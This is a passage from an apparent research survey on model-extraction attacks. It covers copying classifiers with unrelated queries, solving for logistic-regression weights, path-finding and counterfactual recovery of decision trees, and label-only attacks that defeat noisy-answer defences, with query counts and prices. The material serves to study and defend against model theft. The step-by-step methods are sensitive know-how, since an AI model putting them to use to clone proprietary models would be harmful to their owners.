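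These figures are probably percentage points, although the paper does not say so. Its appendix describes a rise in accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24% as an improvement of 20.8%, which is the difference in points, whereas the relative increase would be 79%. The mixing test in *D-ADD* also fits this reading. Without a defence, adding CIFAR-100 images to 500 real CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set) raised the clone's accuracy by 51 points.

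Shafran and colleagues conclude that real data matters more than anything else, including the strategy for choosing queries. Their results show that unrelated queries add little for a copier who already has plenty of real images. The next table instead shows how much real images add for a copier who already has unrelated ones, using *D-ADD*'s results for targets without a defence. The unrelated images were CIFAR-100 pictures for the CIFAR-10 target and indoor scenes for the flower classifier.

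| Target | Real images | Clone, real images only | Clone, real and unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | – | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 36.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70.5% | 89.4% |
| Flowers | 0 | – | 82.4% |
| Flowers | 100 | 31.6% | 80.6% |
| Flowers | 500 | 51.8% | 85.9% |

In these experiments, real images improved the copier's result by at most a few points. CIFAR-100 is closely related to CIFAR-10, so the first three rows are a favourable case for the copier. Indoor scenes are much less related to flowers, yet 15,620 of them produced a far more accurate clone than 500 photographs of flowers did.

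Related and unrelated queries can largely replace each other, so whichever kind the copier adds second appears to contribute little. Unrelated queries added only 1.4% for a copier who already had about 25,000 images from the target's training set and had little left to learn, so this small gain does not mean that unrelated queries are weak.

### The target as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues studied attackers who have real images, training clones on the target's full probabilities, its top class alone, or the true labels. All three produced clones of nearly equal accuracy, and with 30% of the training data, the clones also learned at about the same speed. The researchers conclude that for such attackers the target serves only as a labelling service, and not necessarily the cheapest one.

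They support this with an argument from probability. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that an input $x$ occurs in the task with the label $y$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)}$$

A copier who knew $P(x,y)$ for every label could classify inputs without the target. A copier who knew only $P(x)$, or how likely an input is to belong to the task, could choose suitable queries but would still need labels for them. If the target gives useful answers only to task inputs, those labels are all the copier can get from it. This is true of the hybrid target, but ordinary targets' answers to unrelated inputs also help train clones.

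Whether the labels are worth buying then depends on their price. Shafran and colleagues use the example of labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the test images. This would cost \$2,400 at Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, or \$2,000 at Google's price. The paper gives the \$2,400 total but attributes it to Google.

Truong and colleagues' attack trains a generator and needs 20 million queries. To cost less than the labels, each query would have to be cheaper than

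$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012$$

or 12 cents per 1,000. A copier who sends only 3,000 real images could pay up to 80 cents for each answer before reaching the same total.

Twenty million queries would cost \$20,000 to \$40,000 at the \$1 to \$2 per 1,000 that Orekondy and colleagues found commercial services charge. The argument is therefore convincing for attacks of this kind, but it is much weaker for Knockoff Nets, whose 60,000 queries would cost \$60 to \$120. That is at most a twentieth of the price of the labels, although the clone would probably be somewhat less accurate than the target.

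Even a copier who has real images may save money by having the target label them. At these prices, an answer from the target costs 0.1 to 0.2 cents, while a human label costs 4 cents. The prices come from different years and services, and an owner could charge more. But if the target's labels are still much cheaper than human ones, copying isn't harmless just because the target serves only as a labelling service.

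The difference can be much larger when labelling requires expertise. Shafran and colleagues accept that there may be no cheaper source of labels for medical data. If a specialist charged \$5 to grade a retina scan, labelling the 34,100 scans used to train Orekondy and colleagues' target would cost \$170,500, compared with at most \$120 for 60,000 queries.

However, copying with ImageNet photographs worked least well on the retina classifier. To make a more accurate clone, the copier would need unlabelled scans, which are much harder to obtain than photographs of everyday objects.

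## Exact recovery of linear models and decision trees

Knockoff Nets and similar attacks train a clone to imitate the target. But an attacker who knows that the target is a linear model or a decision tree can often recover the model directly from its answers. Tramèr and colleagues showed how to do this with queries made of random numbers.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression with $d$ input features has $d$ weights $w$ and a bias $b$. It works like the last layer of a network, except that its features are the inputs themselves, so the copier knows them exactly and has no earlier layers to learn. The log-odds for an input $x$ are $w \cdot x + b$, so each probability the model returns gives the copier one linear equation in the weights and bias. Solving for all of them takes $d+1$ independent equations, which random inputs almost always provide.

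Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several two-class datasets this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each clone predicted the same class as its target on every test input and every random input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price, 113 queries would cost about 6 cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training a model on more records doesn't make it more expensive to copy.

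A model with $c$ classes has $c(d+1)$ parameters. Tramèr and colleagues sent one query per parameter, up to 650 for a digit classifier with 64 features, and again matched the target on every tested input. They treated the equations as non-linear and solved them by minimising a loss, much as in ordinary training. For the usual softmax form, $d+1$ suitable queries are in principle enough for any number of classes, so the digit classifier would need only 65 rather than 650.

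Imitation training also minimises a loss on the target's answers. Here, however, the clone has exactly the target's form and the loss has a single minimum, so the search cannot settle on a wrong solution. Small neural networks lack this guarantee. For one with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, fidelity on test data was 98.7% with 2,225 queries and 99.96% with 11,125.

In kernel logistic regression, a less common model, the unknowns include stored training examples, so solving the equations reveals training data as well as weights. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model that stored 20 images of digits, then solved 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns, starting from random guesses. The solution included recognisable versions of the stored images.

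Commercial services may transform the inputs before applying the weights. By default, Amazon divided each numeric feature into ranges and learned a separate weight for each range. The copier finds where the ranges begin and end by changing one feature and looking for jumps in the probability. For a model that predicts income, this search and the equation-solving together took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. The clone matched the target on every tested input.

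### Finding the paths through a tree

Equation-solving does not work on a decision tree, because every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer. For trees, Tramèr and colleagues developed path-finding, which changes one feature at a time and records which leaf the input reaches. The attacker needs a way to tell the leaves apart. The prediction service BigML returned a confidence value calculated from the training examples in the leaf, and the combination of class and confidence is often unique to one leaf.

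Suppose that a bank's tree uses two features, income in thousands and age, both between 0 and 100. It has three leaves:

| Income | Age | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 | Any | Refuse, 0.90 |
| Above 40 | At most 30 | Refuse, 0.70 |
| Above 40 | Above 30 | Approve, 0.85 |

The copier knows only the two features and their ranges, and proceeds as follows:

1. The copier sends a random applicant with an income of 60 and an age of 50. The tree returns "approve, 0.85".
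2. The copier keeps the age at 50 and tries incomes of 0 and 100. The answer at 0 is "refuse, 0.90", so another leaf begins somewhere below 60. Trying 30, then 45, and continuing to halve the interval leads to the threshold of 40.
3. The copier returns the income to 60 and tries ages of 0 and 100. The answer at 0 is "refuse, 0.70", and the same kind of search finds the threshold of 30. The first applicant's leaf therefore covers incomes above 40 and ages above 30.
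4. These searches have also revealed two new leaves. The copier repeats the procedure from an input in each, such as (20, 50) and (60, 10), and finds the limits of both.
5. No new leaves have appeared, so the copier has the whole tree.

Nobody aged 0 earns 60,000, but the tree sorts this input like any other.

Checking the two ends of a range is enough because each leaf covers a rectangular region, so if both ends fall in the same leaf, every point between them does too. This fails when two leaves return the same class and confidence. Suppose another tree returns "refuse" with a confidence of 0.90 for everyone under 30 and everyone over 60. A copier who starts at age 20 gets the same output at ages 0 and 100, and wrongly concludes that age does not matter.

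BigML also accepted inputs with missing features. The tree stopped at the first node that tested a missing feature and returned that node's answer, so an empty input gave the root's answer. Filling in one feature at a time then showed which feature the root tested. The copier could recover the tree this way from the top down.

Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on trees that BigML users had published. The table gives the results for six of them, with fidelity measured on test data.

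| Tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct answers | Queries, complete inputs | Fidelity | Queries, incomplete inputs | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |
| Loan risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Happiness | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% | 2,752 | 100% |
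| Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| Preferred way of cooking steak | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |

Both versions recovered every tree whose leaves all had distinct answers. Extracting the steak tree with complete inputs took few queries only because the search missed many of its leaves. The spam clone made with complete inputs agreed with its target on 100% of random inputs but only 87.20% of test emails, so it missed leaves that real emails reach but random inputs almost never do.

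### When the target returns only labels

If the owner withholds the confidence values that both methods rely on, a linear model's hard label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. An older method by Lowd and Meek searches along lines for points where the label changes. Each of these points nearly satisfies $w \cdot x + b = 0$, which is again a linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this method, 50 times as many as they needed with probabilities.

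Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the number of queries with active learning. Their method keeps track of the weight vectors that fit all the answers so far and constructs each new query to rule out as many of them as possible. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors after scaling both to length one. For a model with 64 features, 900 queries brought $\varepsilon$ down to 0.0001, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's price. If the model returned probabilities, 65 queries would be enough.

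Even when the target randomly gave the wrong label 40% of the time, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered the 64-feature model to the same precision, with 36,546 queries. A subtler defence answers each query with a slightly different, randomly drawn linear model. These models often disagree near the boundary, so the answers there are close to random, and active learning fails because it sends most of its queries to that region.

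Random queries get around this defence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew points uniformly from a sphere, reversed the sign of those with a negative label, and averaged them. The resulting vector has roughly the same direction as the weights, because the errors tend to cancel out. This method took at most 10,000 queries to reach an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, but some 10 million to reach about 0.001, which would cost \$1,000.

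They also copied kernel support vector machines from labels alone, by repeatedly querying whichever random point was closest to the current clone's boundary. This took between 48 and 1,001 queries on four datasets, compared with 901 to 11,301 for a similar method by Tramèr and colleagues. The comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because three of its four clones were 3 to 4 points less accurate.

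For trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a method that considers random inputs one at a time. For each one, it compares the best tree so far with an alternative that would label the input differently. If both trees fit the earlier answers about equally well, the copier sends the input as a query. Otherwise, it does so with some smaller probability. The table compares this method with path-finding, which had access to the leaf identifiers.

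| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Queries, path-finding | Queries, labels only | Clone's accuracy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| Happiness | 79.0% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |
| Iris (flower species) | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| Steak | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |

Withholding the identifiers made the two largest attacks about 13 times as expensive. It also made the result less certain, because the clones are approximations and similar accuracy does not prove that two trees agree. The steak clone was 21 points more accurate than its target, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test inputs.

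Exact recovery from labels can be much harder. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour for trees with yes-or-no features. It needs a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of inputs on which the clone may be wrong. In a tree of depth $\delta$, a leaf may cover only $2^{-\delta}$ of all inputs, so an exact copy requires an $\varepsilon$ below that. This would explain why Tramèr and colleagues describe the number of queries as growing with $2^\delta$. A tree that is one long chain with 21 leaves has depth 20, so $2^\delta$ is about a million. With leaf identifiers, the number of queries grows only with the number of leaves times the number of features.

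### Copying trees from counterfactual explanations

Some services explain their decisions with a counterfactual, an input close to the client's own that gets a different prediction. A bank might tell a refused applicant that an income of 41,000 would have led to approval. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses these explanations to recover trees and random forests exactly.

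Their method requires the closest possible counterfactual. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a region $E$ of the input space, this is

$$x' \in \arg\min_{z \in E} d(x,z) \quad\text{such that}\quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

where $d$ measures distance. The copier begins with the whole input space and queries its centre. The counterfactual differs from the centre in at least one feature, and its value for that feature marks a threshold of the model. The copier divides the region there and repeats the process in each part. If a region contains no counterfactual, the model gives the same prediction throughout it, and the copier can leave it alone.

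In the loan example, the centre is (50, 50), which the tree approves. The nearest refused input has an income of 40, so the copier divides the space at that income. The lower part's centre is (20, 50), which the tree refuses, and this part contains no counterfactual. The upper part's centre is (70, 50), and the nearest refused input has an age of 30, so the copier divides this part at that age. It then queries each half once and finds no more counterfactuals. After five queries, the copier has recovered every decision the tree makes and proved that none is missing.

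Let $s_i$ be the number of different thresholds that the model uses for feature $i$. The worst-case number of queries that Khouna and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$2\prod_i (s_i+1) - 1$$

Confirming a tree with $n$ thresholds takes at least $2n+1$ queries, even for someone who already knows the tree. The loan tree has one threshold per feature, so the attack's figure is 7 and this minimum is 5. With ten thresholds on each of five features, the figures are 322,101 and 101. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that keeps dividing the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio between the two.

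In experiments, the number of queries was far below the worst case. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, copying random forests of 5 to 100 trees took between 74 and 148 queries on average, and every copy was exact. One group of forests had more than 9,000 nodes on average. Two earlier attacks, which train a clone on counterfactuals, reached 98% to 100% fidelity on test data with 3,000 queries, but could not guarantee that their clones were exact.

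COMPAS is a favourable case because it has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so thousands of nodes can repeat the same few thresholds. In tests with single trees, the new method usually needed far fewer queries than path-finding, but the gap was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests would resist extraction better than single models, but they did not test this. In principle, counterfactuals can be used to extract a forest too, because a single tree can represent the combined decisions of all its trees. The same argument applies to boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, but Khouna and colleagues tested only single trees and random forests. In their experiments, they also assumed that the service always finds the closest counterfactual and searches whatever region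 the client specifies. The guarantee would not hold for a service that returns approximate explanations.

### Queries that depend on the model's form

Most of these queries are out-of-distribution in the strict sense, but they do not replace the training data as ImageNet photographs do in Knockoff Nets. The copier uses them to solve for a linear model's weights or locate a decision tree's thresholds, so they need not look like real data. For a logistic regression with 40 features, 41 real customer records would give the same solution as 41 random vectors, as long as the equations are independent. A detector that rejects implausible inputs would therefore do little to protect the model.

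The copier must know or guess the target's form. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying several forms in turn, reusing the same recorded answers for each, and checking each resulting clone against further answers from the target. They used this approach on Amazon's service to work out details missing from the documentation.

Two other recent attacks on trees also seek more information per query, which they obtain from the hardware that runs the tree. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a few studies have dealt with extracting trees, while most have concentrated on neural networks. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing attacks through the prediction interface for needing many queries, strong assumptions about the tree or detailed answers. Research on trees thus took a different route from Knockoff Nets, but this is not evidence that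 unrelated data would fail to copy a tree.

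## Whether unrelated queries can copy models that are not deep networks

Copiers have used unrelated photographs and text almost entirely against deep networks, so it is tempting to conclude that the method is mainly one for deep networks. That claim can mean three different things:

- Most published experiments copy deep networks. This is true.
- The target has to be a deep network. This is false as a general rule, although some simpler models reveal very little to queries far from their training data.
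- The clone has to be a deep network that starts from pretrained features. Clones have managed without the pretraining, but there is little evidence on whether a simpler clone could learn a difficult task from unrelated queries.

### What researchers have tried

Of the 97 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues collected on stealing model behaviour, 47 copy image classifiers by training a clone. The most common target is ResNet-34, which 20 papers used, followed by AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet-18 with nine each. Another 13 papers used convolutional networks of their own design. Oliynyk and colleagues' examples from the other 50 papers are also mostly neural networks, including object detectors, language models and networks that process graphs.

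Even among deep networks, the 47 papers cover a narrow range of designs. None reports an attempt to copy a vision transformer or another recent design such as EfficientNet.

Wang and colleagues found "only a few works" on copying decision trees in 2025 and cited three. A year later, Sander and colleagues listed four, and the fourth was the paper by Wang and colleagues. Both lists omit the counterfactual attack by Khouna and colleagues and the decision tree that Papernot and colleagues copied in 2016. Even with these added, there are fewer than ten papers.

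The two counts also use different rules. Oliynyk and colleagues left out papers that measured only transferability and attacks that exploit hardware. Those rules would exclude at least one attack on trees, because Wang and colleagues disturb the processor's voltage while the tree is running.

Researchers have also attacked other simple models. *INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions one attack on text classifiers that use support vector machines or naive Bayes (a method that combines the probabilities of individual words), and another that recovers the training settings of several linear models. Researchers have clearly chosen to study deep networks more often, but this does not mean that they tried unrelated queries on simple models and failed.

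### How much a distant query reveals

A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so an attacker can copy it just as well with unrelated queries as with related ones. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line.

The queries still have to vary enough. Suppose a linear classifier of colour pictures gives the red, green and blue values of one pixel the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. In a greyscale picture the three values are equal, so the answers depend only on the sum of the weights, which is 1.5. A clone that gives each colour a weight of 0.5 therefore agrees with the target on every greyscale picture. But if the pixel is pure red, with a value of 1, the target adds 2 to its score and the clone adds only 0.5. Using colour photographs of almost anything as queries would correct this error.

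A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, another name for the radial basis function kernel, behaves quite differently. It calculates

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

where the $x_i$ are stored training examples, the $a_i$ are their weights, $b$ is a bias, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\gamma = 1$, a stored example at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.37. At a distance of 4, the similarity is $e^{-16}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$.

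Suppose the model stores two examples on a line, one at 0 with weight 1 and one at 2 with weight −1. Its bias is 0.2, and it predicts class A if $f$ is positive and class B otherwise.

| Query | $f$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | A |
| 2 | −0.78 | B |
| 6 | 0.20 | A |
| −10 | 0.20 | A |

The copier learns practically nothing but the bias from the last two queries. A service that returned many decimal places would still show a tiny difference from the bias at 6, which is 4 away from the nearest stored example. At a distance of 7, the similarity is about $5 \times 10^{-22}$, which is too small to change 0.2 when added to it in standard computer arithmetic. Rectified linear networks, by contrast, usually become more confident far from their training data.

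Whether an unrelated input counts as distant depends on $\gamma$. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels, for example, has 784 values between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, changing every pixel by 0.2 reduces the similarity to about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. With $\gamma = 1/784$, the similarity is 0.37 even between an all-black picture and an all-white one. Unrelated pictures would therefore reveal almost nothing about a model with $\gamma = 1$, but could reveal a good deal about one with $\gamma = 1/784$.

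Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied some kernel support vector machines from hard labels, using queries chosen from random points. This is possible if the input space is small enough for random points to land near the examples the machine stores. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an unrelated photograph may never come that close.

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives the same answer for every input in a box. The bank's tree in the path-finding example refuses applicants with incomes up to 40,000, and also refuses those aged 30 or under who earn more. Suppose the copier's only queries come from a table of pensioners aged over 60. The tree's answers reveal the income threshold, because it tests everyone's income. But no query reaches the box for young people with high incomes, so the copier doesn't learn the age rule and the clone would approve all of these applicants.

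Queries spread over the full range reveal the rule easily. If the copier draws ages and incomes at random between 0 and 100, 18% of the queries fall in the missing box. The chance that 100 such queries all miss it is about two in a billion.

Larger trees divide the input space into smaller boxes. If a box covers a thousandth of the space, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random queries will all miss it, and real inputs may be concentrated in boxes this small. Even so, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied trees using only random inputs and hard labels. Their result shows that queries made without any real data can work on models that are not deep networks.

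A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the most common class among the closest ones. Its answers to distant queries therefore depend only on the outermost examples. Suppose a classifier that uses the single closest example stores an A at 0, a B at 1 and another A at 2. Every query below 0.5 or above 1.5 gets the answer A, so a copier that sends no queries between 0.5 and 1.5 never discovers class B.

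### Copying five kinds of digit classifier

Papernot and colleagues compared model families directly. They trained five models on 50,000 MNIST digits and copied each one from hard labels, using deep networks and logistic regressions as clones. As in their main attack, they started with seed inputs and generated new queries by changing earlier ones in directions to which the clone's output was sensitive. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports the same results in more detail.

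The table shows fidelity on test digits after nine rounds. "Alternating" means the copier periodically reversed the direction of the steps, and "limited" means the copier also restricted the number of new queries per round.

| Clone and queries | Deep network | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, basic | 78.0% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 62.8% | 81.8% |
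| Deep, alternating | 89.3% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Deep, alternating and limited | 82.9% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 48.6% | 82.5% |
| Logistic, basic | 64.9% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 38.4% | 70.7% |
| Logistic, alternating | 69.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 34.1% | 71.0% |
| Logistic, alternating and limited | 67.9% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 41.9% | 70.9% |

The best clone of the logistic regression did as well as the best clone of the deep network, so the deep network was no easier to copy here. The nearest-neighbour classifier was not much harder to copy, although it has no learned weights.

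However, all these attacks started from 100 MNIST test images, which come from the same collection as the targets' training data, so the copier had real examples of the task. The experiment is good evidence that a clone can imitate many kinds of model, but it doesn't test whether unrelated pictures would have been enough.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree was harder to copy because its answers change in sudden jumps. But their method needs a clone with a gradient, so they could not use a tree as the clone. Khouna and colleagues found that trees and random forests were both easier to extract when the clone came from the same model family. The tree's low score of 62.8% may therefore reflect the mismatch between the two models as much as the tree itself, and it is still far above the 10% or so that guessing would score.

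Papernot and colleagues write that logistic clones outperformed deep ones against the logistic regression and the support vector machine. Their table shows this only for the support vector machine with limited queries, where logistic clones scored 79.2% and deep ones 77.2%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* more cautiously describes the two kinds of clone as competitive for these targets.

The best logistic clone of the logistic regression reached only 84.0%, whereas equation-solving produces exact copies. The clone took about 51,000 queries, but if the target returned its probabilities, 785 suitable queries would in principle be enough for a model with 784 input pixels. Logistic regression is not especially hard to copy, so the weak result comes from the method and the hard labels.

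*Transferability in Machine Learning* also tried support vector machines as clones. They matched 79.8% of the answers of a target from their own family, but only 12.0% of the answers from the deep network and the logistic regression, which is close to guessing. The paper suggests that the way support vector machines are trained, and the boundaries they learn, may explain the poor match. Being linear cannot be the whole explanation, because the logistic clones were also linear and did far better. The support vector machines also used a different rule for making new queries, which moved each input according to the weights for its predicted class. The paper calls for tests of other rules.

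The same approach worked on commercial services. Papernot and colleagues had Amazon and Google each train a digit classifier. They found from the documentation that Amazon's was a logistic regression, but Google had not disclosed what kind of model it used. They trained a logistic regression clone of each on 800 queries and used it to make adversarial examples, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of these examples and Google's 88.9%.

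A deep network can be harder to fool with adversarial examples than other kinds of model. In a separate test that involved no copying, *Transferability in Machine Learning* trained one model from each family on the full MNIST training set and tried each model's adversarial examples on the others. The decision tree misclassified 47% to 89% of the examples, depending on which model they came from, and the deep network misclassified 1% to 38%.

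### Models trained on tables

Linear models and trees are often used on tabular data, in which each row is a record and each column is a feature. *First to Possess His Statistics* (2021) describes tabular data as the most common kind in practical machine learning. It presents an attack that copies tabular models without requiring the copier to collect data, and notes that earlier studies of model stealing had rarely tested tabular data.

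In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on five families of tabular classifier, using six datasets. The copier began with one to five real records per class, received the target's probabilities, and trained a clone from the same family as the target.

Magara and colleagues wanted to know whether a service makes its model easier to copy by explaining its predictions. LIME, a popular explanation method, divides each numeric feature into ranges and reports which range an input falls in. An earlier attack, Autolycus, used the edges of these ranges as feature values in its next queries. Magara and colleagues found that using the edges, instead of changing a feature by a fixed amount, improved fidelity by up to 41 percentage points.

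The edges of LIME's ranges can help so much because they can lie across a threshold that small changes don't reach. Suppose a quarter of a bank's applicants are under 30, half are under 45 and three quarters are under 60, and the bank's tree has a threshold at age 42. If a copier starts with an applicant aged 35 and changes the age by one year, the new queries, at 34 and 36, stay in the same box. LIME would report the range from 30 to 45, and a query at the upper edge, 45, crosses the threshold.

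By default, LIME's edges are quartiles of background data and don't depend on the target. Magara and colleagues therefore had the copier calculate edges from other records of the same kind, which worked about as well as LIME's. Their own attack, Cutpurse, uses edges calculated this way and doesn't request explanations. It also creates more varied queries and searches for class boundaries between pairs of inputs that the target classifies differently. On targets with continuous features, its fidelity was 7.0 points higher than Autolycus's when Autolycus had LIME's edges, and 16.3 points higher when it didn't.

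Their results suggest that a copier of a tabular model gains a good deal from knowing the typical values in each column. This is less than having complete records, but it is still information about the task's data. The attacks on trees by Wang and colleagues and by Sander and colleagues also assume that the copier knows the range of each feature. Sander and colleagues argue that these ranges are often documented or obvious, as with human height. An unrelated table would supply neither the ranges nor the typical values.

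Cutpurse needs real records, and when it creates varied queries, it discards any that lie too far from those records, so it does not test unrelated queries. Magara and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to attacks without data.

None of these works repeats the Knockoff Nets experiment with a tree or a Gaussian-kernel machine. That would mean sending real records from an unrelated source to the target and training a clone on the target's answers. Such a test may well exist, since research outside image classification is scattered. The closest evidence comes from random queries, which can cover the whole range of every feature, while real records from an unrelated table probably would not.

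### Whether the clone has to be deep and pretrained

Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, only 18 report how the clone started. Nine of these trained it from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both. These counts do not support the earlier statement by Gong and colleagues that almost all existing attacks start the clone from a publicly available pretrained model.

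The method does not require pretraining, although the other 29 papers might still favour it. At least 11 papers trained some of their clones from scratch, and the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mazeika and colleagues showed that such clones can be accurate.

There is much less evidence on whether the clone has to be deep. In the digit experiments, a logistic regression clone matched at most 69.2% of the deep target's answers. Amazon's logistic regression classified 92.2% of the test images correctly, so a good linear clone should have agreed with an accurate deep network far more often. The queries or the training must have lowered the clone's agreement.

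On harder tasks, the main limit is probably the type of model used as the clone, which better queries cannot change. A linear model that works directly on pixels is unlikely to tell 200 species of bird apart, even when trained on correctly labelled photographs of all of them.

A copier with unrelated queries also needs a clone that extrapolates well, and the families differ greatly in this. Suppose a bank uses a logistic regression with income, in thousands, as its only feature. Its log-odds of approving an applicant are

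$$\frac{\text{income} - 40}{10}$$

The copier has only applicants with incomes between 60 and 100, all of whom the bank approves. At an income of 20, the target's log-odds are −2, so it approves the applicant with probability 0.12.

A logistic clone recovers the formula from any two of the target's probabilities, so it also outputs 0.12 for an income of 20. A decision tree trained on the same data has no threshold below 60, so it treats an income of 20 like one of 60 and approves with a probability of at least 0.88. Far from its training data, a clone with a narrow Gaussian kernel outputs its bias, whatever its value. A rectified linear network continues in a straight line once it is far enough from its data, though the slope may be wrong.

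The logistic clone is the best of the four here because it has the same form as the target. A deep clone would be a poor choice for copying this bank's model, but it has an advantage with photographs because the other families do not learn features.

A simple model could, however, use features from a deep network. For example, an engineer might train a support vector machine on the features that a network pretrained on ImageNet extracts from photographs. A copier with the same network could train the clone on the same kind of features. Unrelated photographs might then work well as queries, because they would vary in the features that both models use. If the copied model had a narrow Gaussian kernel or was a large tree, the photographs could still miss the regions of feature space that matter. These predictions are based on how the models work, and none of the experiments tests them.

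### Why research has concentrated on images and text

One likely reason is the format of the inputs. A copier can resize any photograph to fit any image classifier, which let Pal and colleagues use a single collection of photographs against three image classifiers. Similarly, a text classifier accepts any sentence. But the columns of a table are specific to a task. A table of wine measurements does not fit a service that expects an applicant's income, age and occupation. If the copier entered each wine's alcohol content as an income, every income would be close to zero.

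For a table, drawing random values from each column's range is easier than adapting someone else's data, because the formats differ. This difference may have steered researchers away from experiments with adapted data, but this is an inference.

Pretrained features may be another reason. Oliynyk and colleagues note that public pretrained models are more available for some kinds of data than others. According to *First to Possess His Statistics*, general techniques that speed up training on images and text do not carry over easily to tables.

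Since 2021, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on many different tables. These models would make a good test of the conjecture that pretrained features are what tabular copiers lack. If it is correct, a clone built on one of them should need fewer queries than a clone trained from scratch.

Attacks designed for simple models can also copy them exactly. Equation-solving copies a logistic regression with so few queries that a copier has little reason to train a clone on 60,000 answers. Research on trees often has a different goal. Wang et al. and Sander et al. want to recover a tree's whole structure, including features that it tests more than once on the same path, which an accurate clone would not necessarily reproduce. They argue that the structure can reveal something about the training data.

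But exact attacks do not always work. Sander and colleagues report that earlier attacks on trees often performed poorly or failed completely when the service did not return the detailed answers they relied on. Imitation with random or unrelated queries could still be useful in such cases.

The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers, 21 trained a target on MNIST and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, the most common datasets after CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to reuse the datasets of earlier attacks so that results are comparable, but this also gives researchers a reason to keep working on the same image tasks.

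It is harder to argue that research follows what companies deploy, because Amazon was already selling predictions from logistic regressions in 2016, and BigML from decision trees. Sander and colleagues describe trees as widely used in medicine, credit scoring and network intrusion detection.

Limits on queries may make simple models easier to copy than deep networks in practice. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which most deployed models could not be queried at all. The second most common answer was that queries were unlimited, but some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000. With 1,000 queries, a copier could solve for the parameters of a two-class logistic regression with up to 999 features, but could send only a sixtieth of the photographs that Orekondy and colleagues used.
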